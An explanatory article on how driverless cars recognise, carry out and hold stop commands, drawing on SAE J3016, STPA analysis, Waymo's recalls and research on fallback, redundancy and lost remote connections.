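# Driverless car safety: how the software is validated, and what happens when a car does not stop on command

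## What a driverless car's software does and who can tell it to stop

In a driverless car, hardware and software do the driving, and no human supervises from the driver's seat. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). Most people encounter driverless cars as robotaxis, which passengers order through an app. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla and the Amazon subsidiary Zoox also offer rides, and Chinese companies such as Pony.ai run their own fleets.

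A robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat to brake when a police officer raises a hand, so an instruction to stop has to go through the software. The software must recognise the instruction, find a safe way to carry it out, and keep the car still for as long as the instruction lasts.

### The size of the service in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). It reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). By one count, the cars operate in 15 US metropolitan areas (The Last Driver License Holder, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026), but most of them are in a few places. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 are in San Francisco, more than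 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a few dozen each in Denver and San Antonio (cited in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, 2026). In late October, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a single week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

Ride counts are most reliable in California, where a state regulator collects them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars had no passenger for nearly half their miles, which matters for stop commands because an empty car has nobody inside to notice a problem. Nationally, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week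 in February, and Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. In October, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that the company's cars had driven more than 300 million miles under automated control.

Firm fleet counts for the other operators are harder to find. Hively (2026) noted in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that Tesla and Zoox were both expanding in September. Uber and Pony.ai plan to deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe, according to a headline that ran alongside The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Reports of expansion and planned deployments don't allow a fair comparison of fleet sizes.

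### Driver assistance and driverless driving

The standard terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a professional association of engineers. Engineers usually call the document J3016. ISO's technically equivalent international text, published under the same title in 2021, is due for revision, so some of the wording below may change.

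J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which parts of the "dynamic driving task". This task consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination.

At Level 0 a person does all of this. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, and a Level 2 system controls both. At both levels the driver must keep watching the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 upwards the ADS performs the whole task. A Level 3 system still relies on a person who is ready to take over when it issues a request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person because it can bring the car to a stable stop by itself, but it works only under certain conditions. A Level 5 system doesn't have that restriction.

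The share of a journey that a car can drive by itself is a poor guide to whether it is driverless. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a system in selected California cities in December 2026 that drives from point to point. But it is a driver-assistance system, and the person behind the wheel remains responsible for braking. A robotaxi that carries passengers inside a fixed service area, with nobody on hand to take over, fits Level 4.

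SAE International states that a manufacturer assigns a level to express its design intention, that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level, and that the document defining the levels sets no performance requirements. A level is therefore not a safety grade. A car designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road tests, even with a trained safety operator in the seat to take over. A regulator can learn from the level what role the maker intends for the human, but very little about how well the car will obey a police officer.

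### What the car does when a trip cannot continue

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it to work in. These can include the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When conditions change mid-trip, as when heavy rain hides the lane markings, the ADS has to determine whether the change is brief enough to drive through.

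If it isn't, or if some part of the system fails, the ADS starts its fallback. At Level 4 the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under this definition, the car may pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and summon help, or it may just stop in its lane. Which of these is acceptable depends on the fault, the road and the traffic.

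J3016 has no entry for the minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) take their definition partly from a regulation, which describes a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. They add that a car that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless, and that a minimal risk manoeuvre can still leave more risk than society would accept.

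If the ADS itself fails, for example because both main and backup power are lost, the vehicle may have a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its current path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from the minimal risk condition. The two kinds of stop can look identical to a bystander, so an investigator who finds a car stationary in a live lane needs to know whether the ADS selected that spot or had already failed.

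People can also step in from a distance, through remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, a worker gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS continues to drive. For example, the worker might see through the cameras that a large object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the ADS to proceed. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates in real time and can overrule the ADS. Both depend on a wireless link, and Brettin and colleagues point out that the car needs an automatic fallback on board for when the link drops.

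### One pass through a junction

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional driving software as a chain of four modules: perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 30 mph. The light is red, a cyclist is riding alongside and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.

The software starts with perception, turning raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a moving cyclist to the right, a pedestrian standing still and a red light ahead. It also has to work out which light governs which lane, since a large junction may have several lights in view showing different colours.

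The prediction software then estimates where everything that can move will be over the next few seconds. For example, the pedestrian will probably wait but might step out, and the cyclist will probably stop at the line but might turn across the car's path.

Planning computes a path and speed that avoid those possible conflicts and comply with traffic law. Here, the red light means the car must stop at the line. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a fairly gentle deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it is about 30 metres. Each second before the brakes come on adds another 13 metres, so a car that correctly decides to brake may still do so too late to stop at the line.

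Control converts the plan into brake force and steering angle, and corrects for such things as a slope or a wet surface.

The whole chain repeats many times a second. When the light turns green, the next pass produces a new plan and the car moves off. In a design like this, a car stays stopped only while the latest plan keeps it stopped. Even after a stop command, it may start again if the reason for stopping drops out of the scene description. If engineers want the car to stay stopped until somebody releases it, they have to build that in.

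A police officer may stand in the junction with a palm raised towards the car while the light is green. Perception then has to identify the officer as a person with authority who is giving an order, not just as a pedestrian, and planning has to rank that order above the light. Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual division into perception, planning and control doesn't explicitly represent these abilities, and that such scenes are rare in the data developers use to train the software.

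End-to-end driving replaces much of the chain with a learned model that goes from sensor data to a driving path, or directly to steering and braking. Engineers train it largely on examples of driving and do not specify each intermediate step. The model can use details that a hand-designed interface might discard, such as the slight turn of an officer's shoulders, but its failures are harder to locate. If a modular car drives past an officer, engineers may be able to tell from its logs whether the perception software missed the person or the planning software gave the gesture too little weight. With a single network, they may have no obvious place to look.

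Tandon and colleagues describe end-to-end designs as beginning to challenge modular ones. Hybrids also exist, and Walford (2026) reported in another November news roundup that the Japanese company TIER IV has laid out plans for a hybrid version of Autoware, the open-source driving software. Outsiders can't easily establish which design each large robotaxi fleet runs today, but the distinction may matter less than it seems. Brettin and colleagues note that an end-to-end model must still contain the same capabilities implicitly, so the four stages remain a usable checklist for a stop command whatever the architecture.

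### Who can give a stop command

A stop command is any instruction to stop, or to stay stopped, from a source the car should obey. Because the car has no driver, each source can communicate the command only in certain ways.

| Source | What it has to act with | How the command arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals, signs and barriers | Colour, shape, position | Through the car's sensors |
| Police officers, firefighters, road workers, crossing guards | Gestures, voice, uniform, flashing lights; a call to the operator | Through the sensors, or by way of remote staff |
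| Passengers | A stop control in the cabin; a call to support staff | As an electronic request to the ADS, or by way of remote staff |
| Remote staff | Advice to the ADS, or live controls where the system allows remote driving | Over a wireless link |
| Safety operators in test vehicles | Brake pedal, steering wheel or another takeover control | Directly, from inside the car |

Only the safety operator is in a position at all like an ordinary driver's, and a driverless service has no safety operator.

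Officers and road workers have high authority over a driverless car but little direct control of it. When one of them directs traffic by hand, the order overrides the signs and lights, but the car still has to detect it through its sensors. Under SAE International's definitions, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a certain stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only creates conditions that the ADS senses. If the sensing fails, the officer has to go through the operator's staff, which Tandon and colleagues stress adds delay at scenes where responders act within seconds.

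A passenger's control, by contrast, leaves little doubt about what the person wants, but the car may comply in different ways. In a vehicle with no driving controls, SAE International envisages something like an emergency stop lever, which would signal the software rather than act on the wheels as a brake pedal does. When a passenger pulls it, the ADS either reaches a minimal risk condition, for instance on an adjacent shoulder, or stops in its path.

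A remote driver can brake the car. A remote assistant, as J3016 defines the role, gives advice to help a trip continue, which means getting a stuck car moving again. An order to halt fits that definition only loosely, as a revised goal for the ADS. A company that relies on its assistants to stop a car needs to have designed and tested that function separately.

### Two opposite failures

A driverless car can fail to stop when told, or it can stop where stopping causes harm. Tandon and colleagues collected publicly documented incidents of both kinds. In one, a driverless car drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. In others, robotaxis stopped in travel lanes and blocked buses, streetcars or emergency vehicles. Most of the incidents they list are harmful stops, but they searched for problems with stopping, so the list can't show which failure is more common.

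In conventional safety reasoning, the second failure is less serious because a car that moves less is assumed to be less likely to hit anything. That is sensible for a car with a failing sensor on a quiet street, but much less so when an ambulance is behind the car or fast traffic is approaching around a blind bend.

Reducing one failure can also make the other worse. If engineers set the software to treat almost any raised arm as an order, it will rarely miss an officer, but it will also stop for people hailing taxis and waving to friends. If they require stronger evidence of authority, the car will make fewer needless stops but drive past more officers. Better recognition reduces both errors, though probably not to zero. At September's rate of about 1.5 million rides a month in California, even a failure that affects one ride in a million would occur once or twice a month.

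## Following a stop command through the car to find where it can fail

When a driverless car passes an officer who has told it to stop, the fault may lie anywhere between the officer's signal and the brakes. An engineer can narrow it down by splitting the process into eight steps. Somebody issues the command, and it reaches the car. The software recognises it as an order to stop and accepts that it comes from someone with authority. The planner turns the order into a path and a speed, and the brakes carry out the plan. The car then has to stay stopped, and move again only when something releases it.

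| Step | Typical fault | How it looks from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | Nobody notices the danger in time | The car drives on and nobody has signalled to it |
| Delivered | A parked lorry hides the officer from the cameras, or a remote worker's message is lost | The car drives on at normal speed although somebody gave the command |
| Recognised | The perception software labels the officer as an ordinary pedestrian | The car steers around the officer, or slows as it would for anyone near the road |
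| Accepted as legitimate | The software registers the gesture but misjudges who is making it | The car passes a real officer, or halts for a prankster |
| Acted on by the planner | Another goal outranks stopping | The car slows or hesitates, then continues |
| Executed by the brakes | The braking is too weak for the speed or the road surface | The brake lights come on but the car overshoots |
| Held | A later plan replaces the one that kept the car still | The car stops, then moves off while the order still stands |
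| Released | The software misses the signal to go, or accepts one from the wrong person | The car blocks the road after the officer waves it on, or leaves early |

A bystander's observations can narrow down where a stop command failed, but they rarely identify the exact point. A car that goes by at normal speed may never have received the command, may have misread it, or may have rejected it. Other behavior is also ambiguous. In a 2022 incident collected by Tandon and colleagues, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that was driving at night without headlights. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. The software may have lost the instruction to stay stopped, or it may have been moving the car to a better place to wait. Only the car's own records can distinguish these explanations, so the software needs to log,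 with times, what it detected, how much authority it assigned to the person and which plan it selected.

### Analysing a car in which nothing has broken

Many established methods of safety analysis start from parts that might fail. They work less well when a car doesn't stop even though its cameras, computers and brakes are all working. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) illustrates the problem with NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded as planned and the vibration set off the touchdown sensors. The computer then shut down the engines, as specified, and the lander fell to the surface at 50 mph. The engineers' safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods, had missed that the software lacked a requirement that would have kept the engines on.

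Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process, gets feedback from it and relies on an internal picture of the process's state, which can be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps: listing the losses and hazards to prevent, drawing a diagram of who controls what, identifying commands that would be unsafe, and working out how each could come about.

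In a diagram for a robotaxi, the ADS sits in the middle. It controls the brakes, while officers, passengers and remote staff have varying degrees of control over it. Leveson and Thomas warn that "control is different from obedience", so an arrow from the officer to the car shows only that the officer has authority. The analyst still has to find out whether the car will comply.

For the stop command, two hazards matter most. A moving car may enter a space it should have stayed out of, or a stationary car may endanger or obstruct other people. The ADS can produce one or both in four ways:

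- It doesn't command a stop when one is needed, for instance while an officer ahead has a palm raised.
- It commands a stop where stopping does harm, such as on a level crossing or in the path of an ambulance. Braking too hard or too weakly also belongs here.
- It commands the stop too late to halt before the officer, or so early that the car halts in the middle of the junction before the one the officer is guarding.
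- It ends the stop too soon, or keeps the car still after the officer has waved it on.

Every entry has to name a context, because whether a braking command is safe depends on the situation. The analyst then inverts each entry to get a requirement. The last entry becomes "the ADS must keep the car stationary until a valid release arrives", which a test engineer can check.

The fourth kind, a command that lasts too long or is stopped too soon, is easy to overlook. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) includes an STPA table for an ADS's braking command that lists abrupt, absent and late braking but marks this kind "N/A". That may suit the scenario the paper examines, but a stop command needs an entry there. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then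 driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. When NHTSA opened an investigation into how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, it described a car that "failed to stop and remain stopped", which treats stopping and staying stopped as separate duties.

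The same step failed again a year later, this time when the command came from police. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled 4,488 cars in November because they did not stay stopped for officers' hand signals.

Leveson and Thomas state that their four categories are provably complete, and they tell analysts to recheck every "not applicable" entry. Only the categories are complete, so somebody still has to think of a situation such as a level crossing or a flood before an entry can cover it. Analysts also consider the worst case and deliberately ignore existing safeguards, so an unsafe command stays on the list even if a remote worker might step in.

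STPA doesn't rank the entries by likelihood or harm. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore combines it with a conventional hazard and risk assessment, which assigns losses and risk measures to the unsafe commands of a car that can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Engineering standards have their own severity ratings and integrity levels for this.

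### How much road a delay uses up

A requirement to stop in time needs a number of seconds. In their worked example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, Leveson and Thomas leave that number "to be determined". For a car, the stopping distance supplies it:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t is the delay between the command and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. A deceleration of 6 metres per second squared is firm braking on a dry road, twice the gentle rate in the earlier junction example.

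At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) with a delay of half a second, the car travels 6.7 metres before braking and 15 metres while braking, or about 22 metres in all. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), it travels 14.5 metres before braking and 70 metres while braking, or about 85 metres in all. The speed has roughly doubled, but the braking distance is nearly five times as long because it grows with the square of the speed.

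At 65 mph, two more seconds of delay add 58 metres to the stopping distance, for a total of about 143. The danger is greater than the extra distance suggests, because at 85 metres, where the prompt car stops, the late car has only just begun to brake and is still doing about 59 mph. If both cars are initially travelling at 30 mph, the late car reaches the prompt car's stopping point before it begins to brake.

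An engineer can also start from the distance available and calculate how long the car has before full braking must begin. Suppose the cameras first get a clear view of an officer from 40 metres away and the car is travelling at 30 mph. Braking takes 15 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or about 1.9 seconds. In that time the software has to follow the arm long enough to read the gesture, check who is making it and compute a new plan, and the brakes have to build up pressure. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the time falls to about three quarters of a second. An officer who has to phone the operator's staff cannot meet either limit. These figures slightly overstate the time available, since the formula assumes a level road and full braking from the first instant.

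Feedback from the brakes can mislead the software as well. In one of Leveson and Thomas's aircraft scenarios, the wheel speed momentarily reads zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. A car on a wet road could have the same fault if its software took stationary wheels to mean that the car had stopped. It is safer to compare wheel speed with an independent measure of the car's motion, such as lidar measurements of fixed objects.

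### The flooded-road recall of May 2026

In Waymo's flooded-road case, the car received no stop command from a person or signal, but the later part of the path was the same as for a stop command. According to Waymo's description, the failure occurred between detection and the brakes.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that the road was in San Antonio and that the water swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

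Waymo recalled the automated driving system (ADS) on 3,791 cars because, on higher-speed roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects standing water. It estimated that all of the recalled cars had this defect. NHTSA wrote in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water".

Thomas sorts the causes of an accident into four classes. In the first, a controller issues the wrong command although its information is right. In the second, it issues the wrong command because its information is wrong or missing. In the third, a correct command goes wrong on the way to the brakes, and in the fourth, it reaches the brakes but does not have the intended effect. The flood accident fits the first class, because the car had detected the water and its brakes were working well enough to slow it.

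Several explanations remain possible. The planner may have had no rule requiring a full stop for impassable water. It may have had one that applied only above a certain level of confidence, in which case the word "potentially" is very important. The software may have underestimated the depth, or the planner may have given more weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. Each would require a different repair. The Next Web's journalist gave the first explanation, writing that the decision system had no hard-stop condition for water. Waymo's filing doesn't support that explanation or any other, because the company left the cause field blank.

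From 20 April, while it developed a final remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when the cars could drive. This interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain, described in the previous section. In STPA terms, it was meant to keep the car out of the dangerous context but did not correct the unsafe command, so it left open how the car should respond once it reached water. Such restrictions can be a sound emergency measure, and all the affected cars had them on the day of the accident, but they depend on knowing in advance where the water will be.

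A month later, on 20 May, an empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It didn't answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which weather-based controls would not catch.

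Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times in the same storm. The second time, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If she is right, that was probably a different fault from the one in the recall. A car that keeps its speed has probably missed the water altogether. A better rule in the planner would fix the fault only when the car has detected something and slowed down.

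Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and several other cities. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Waymo was still relying on pauses in November, when it suspended its Bay Area service during heavy rain (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

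In the same storm, a Waymo car made the opposite error on a partly flooded street in San Francisco. It stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Staying out of the water may well have been right, but a safe response also has to include a way out of the lane. Fixing the San Antonio fault with only a rule to stop at water would lead to more blocked lanes.

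### When the planner ranks another hazard above stopping

A planner has to weigh stopping against other goals. Hard braking on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and a stationary car can block a fire engine. One common design gives each possible plan a penalty for every undesirable feature and selects the plan with the lowest total. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a stop command adds 100 points and braking sharply in front of a close lorry adds 120. The car would then keep driving, even though every module had worked as designed.

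Waymo's school-bus recall is a well-documented case of such a conflict. Its cars had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the ADS could compute that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The features were not new, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. That change exposed a bad ranking in the planner, so a team that retested only the prediction software could easily have missed the fault. The repair reversed the ranking, so staying stopped for the bus now comes before getting out of the way.

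Priorities were also part of the problem on freeways. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the ADS wrongly put avoiding other freeway dangers first, missed the construction zone, or both. The first fault is in planning and the second in recognition, which are different steps on the command's path, and the filing doesn't break down the seven cars by cause. The remedy addressed both steps and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. All the driverless cars had the new software by the end of June. Between 1 October and 9 November, however, Waymo cars had 11 more incidents involving closed lanes, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. Either the new ranking didn't cover every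 case or the cars were still failing to recognise the closures.

Engineers can replace the sum of penalties with a strict order, in which the car uses a lower goal only to choose among plans that already satisfy the higher ones. Avoiding people might come first, then obeying a stop command, then keeping out of other vehicles' way. This makes the car's behaviour easier to check, because small penalties can't add up to outweigh an officer's command. But a stop command should not always take priority. If an officer signals "stop" while the car is crossing a railway line, the car should clear the rails first. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about aviation, where pilots generally have to follow air traffic control but may disobey when the safety of the flight requires it. The exceptions need to be few and written down in advance, so that testers can try each of them.

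### Why the car should not obey everyone

If the car obeys a stop command from anyone, the fourth step in the path disappears and the command becomes easy to abuse. A stranger could raise an arm to keep the car stopped on a dark street with a passenger inside, or to make it block the entrance to a fire station.

One false electronic command could reach many cars at once. To cover deliberate attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask, for each scenario, how an adversary could inject, fake, alter or block the command or the feedback. Here, an attacker might forge a stop or suppress a real one. The Next Web reported that a malfunction in Wuhan in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis standing in traffic. That gives some idea of what a forged stop could do. A remote stop therefore needs proof of who sent it, such as a cryptographic signature. An officer's raised hand can't carry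 a signature, so the software can rely only on appearance and context.

The car has to brake for anyone who steps into its path, whatever their authority, so the problem is smaller than it may seem. Authority matters when the way ahead looks clear, when the car has to stay put after the person has moved aside, and most of all when somebody tells it to go. A stranger who can cancel a police officer's stop might send the car into a crime scene or a cordoned street, which is more serious than the nuisance of halting it for a few seconds.

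These differences suggest requiring different amounts of evidence at different steps. The car could begin to slow on a weak sign of authority and finish checking while it brakes, so that it doesn't travel at full speed for the whole delay. Staying stopped would require stronger evidence, and moving again would require the strongest, ideally a signal from the person who gave the order or from someone with at least the same authority. The car would also need a limit on how long it waits before alerting remote staff, in case the officer has walked away and forgotten it.

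## Choosing how and where the car stops

After accepting a stop command, the software must choose how hard to brake and where to stop. Its options depend on who gave the command. An officer standing in the lane with a raised palm wants the car to stop before it reaches him, while a passenger who wants to get out can usually wait until the car reaches a kerb. A fault limits the options further, because the car can only perform manoeuvres that its remaining equipment allows.

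### Four kinds of stop

| Kind of stop | In its favour | Against it | What must still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Shortest distance to whatever is ahead | The driver behind may not react in time | Brakes, and the power to apply them |
| In-lane stop | Quick, and the car crosses nobody's path | The car blocks the lane and other vehicles may hit it | Brakes, plus enough steering and sensing to follow a bend |
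| Pulling to the kerb or shoulder | Takes the car out of the traffic | The car has to cross a cycle lane or another traffic lane, and the space may be full | All of the above, a view to the side and behind, and a planner that can find a gap |
| Driving on to a safer place | Keeps the car out of tunnels, level crossings and fire station entrances | The car spends the longest time moving with a fault, or against an order | Almost everything, though perhaps at reduced speed |

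These stops take very different amounts of time. Braking firmly from 65 mph, as in the earlier example, takes about five seconds. If the car instead slows at 2 metres per second squared while moving onto the shoulder, it needs about 15 seconds and three times the distance. Driving two kilometres to the next exit at 25 mph takes three minutes, and the backup power has to last that long.

The risk of stopping also depends on the type of road. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider stopping in a motorway lane generally unsafe and stopping on the hard shoulder usually the least risky choice. They rate an in-lane stop in a city as less dangerous than one on a motorway because speed differences are smaller and city drivers are used to stationary cars. These rankings are based on reasoning rather than crash data, but the physics supports them.

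A car that pulls over can still be in the way. Tandon and colleagues list an incident in Austin in 2024 in which several driverless cars pulled over during severe weather but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The planner therefore has to judge each spot, including what other people need it for.

The planner also can't search for a good spot indefinitely. In one workable design, it starts slowing the car at once and keeps a plan for an in-lane stop ready while it looks for a better spot. If it finds none within a set distance, the car stops in its lane. When an officer orders the stop, that distance ends before the car reaches the officer.

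### Spare brakes, steering, power and computing

A human driver whose power brakes fail can press the pedal harder or pull the parking brake. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so its designers need to add backup systems. These can include a second way to apply the brakes, a second set of steering electronics, a separate power supply, and a second computer that can at least stop the car.

The backup systems have to match the kind of stop the designers plan for. A car with backup brakes but no backup steering can still stop in a straight line, but it can't reach the shoulder. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that engineers have studied fallback policy thoroughly, but generally don't use it to design the sensing, computing, network, power, brakes and steering together. If they design each separately, they may pay for a backup that is useless because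 something else has failed at the same time.

Duplication also helps less than one might expect, because a single fault can disable both systems. Suppose a brake system fails once in 10,000 trips. Two such systems with unrelated faults would fail together once in 100 million trips. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a blown shared fuse or the same software bug, the pair would fail about once in a million trips, 100 times as often. Kröger and Brettin cite the nuclear industry, where making failure extremely unlikely takes emergency generators that differ in design, not just more of the same kind.

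*SafeDSE* (2026) catalogues ways for two computers to work together, including one in which both compute the same output and a comparison reveals a fault in either. The comparison doesn't show which computer is wrong, so this arrangement can detect a fault but isn't suitable for driving on after one. In another arrangement, one computer takes over when the other stops, so the function continues. Brakes need this second property because detecting a brake failure doesn't by itself make the car safer.

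*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems can itself fail, and that research on driving algorithms tends to neglect these failures. For example, faulty switching logic could leave a working spare computer idle while the broken one keeps control of the brakes.

### An independent check on the driving software

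The Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio had detected the water and slowed, by the company's account, so backup hardware wouldn't have helped. A second computer running the same software would probably have produced the same plan. To catch this kind of error, a car needs a separate program that can overrule the driving software.

Engineers call the main program the doer and the second one the checker. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which the checker evaluates the doer's output while the car drives. A selector can then approve the doer's plan, reject it, or switch to a fallback channel meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition.

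A checker catches more kinds of failure when it is more separate from the doer, the software it checks. According to *SafeDSE*, a checker on the same processor as the doer can detect an implausible plan, and one on a different processor also keeps working when the doer's hardware fails. A checker written to a different design is less likely to repeat the doer's mistakes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the same idea to perception, using an AI path, a deterministic path without AI, and monitors that can switch between them.

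For the flood, a checker could have enforced a short rule that rejects any plan to drive into water the car has detected and can't confirm is passable. A police officer's stop command is harder to enforce. A checker that only tests plans for collisions will approve a smooth path around an officer standing at the roadside. To enforce the command, it would have to recognise the gesture independently, and simple deterministic software is much better at measuring the distance to an obstacle than at recognising an arm signal.

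A checker is more promising for stop commands that arrive electronically. Engineers can connect the cabin's stop control and the remote stop to both the doer and the checker, and have the checker record that a stop is in force. The checker would then reject every plan to move until a valid release arrived, even if the doer had lost the command. This would address the "held" step in the command's path, where the school-bus failures occurred.

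Every false alarm from a checker causes an unnecessary stop. If the checker evaluates ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, each car makes a needless stop about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet with 4,000 cars on the road at once, that's more than 140 stops an hour. These figures only indicate the scale of the problem, because successive plans resemble one another and false alarms would therefore come in clusters. A checker that stops the car in its lane each time would obstruct a good deal of traffic.

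### When the remote connection drops

If a remote driver is steering a car with no automated driving system (ADS), a lost connection leaves nobody in control. The car can't carry on, because it will soon leave its lane even with the steering held still. Many designs therefore brake straight to a halt. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) examined how this would affect a human driver following close behind.

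The researchers took drone recordings of a straight city street with a limit of 50 km/h (31 mph) and picked out about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another. For each, they simulated the front vehicle losing its connection and braking at 3.41 metres per second squared, while the driver behind reacted after a fixed delay. In one model that driver brakes at a constant rate, and in the other the driver adjusts to the gap and the difference in speed. They then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard.

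| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions, front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions, front vehicle brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

The ranges span the two driver models. US highway engineers assume that drivers take 2.5 seconds to react, and here the driver behind gets no warning because a connection failure isn't visible.

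Some algebra helps explain the pattern. If both vehicles start at speed v and brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by vt, where t is the following driver's reaction time. At 30 mph with a two-second reaction time, that is 27 metres, so anyone following more closely hits the vehicle in front. If the front vehicle brakes half as hard as the one behind, the gap shrinks by only at²/2, where a is the following vehicle's deceleration. With the study's figure for a, that is about 7 metres. But the front vehicle's braking distance doubles from 26 to 53 metres, which is worse for a pedestrian ahead.

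The percentages are not crash rates. Many of the moments come from the same pairs of vehicles a fraction of a second apart, all come from one stretch of road, and the simulation doesn't account for how often connections drop. It also leaves out automatic emergency braking in the following vehicle, which would prevent or soften some of the collisions. Brettin and colleagues claim only that the hazard is plausible enough to need addressing, and their results support that.

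A robotaxi has an ADS on board, but Brettin and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper why this may not solve the problem. Suppose a car reaches roadworks that lie outside its operational design domain (ODD) and calls a remote worker, who guides it through. If the connection drops halfway along, the car depends on an ADS that its makers had not designed for roadworks, so it might stop safely, but nobody can count on that.

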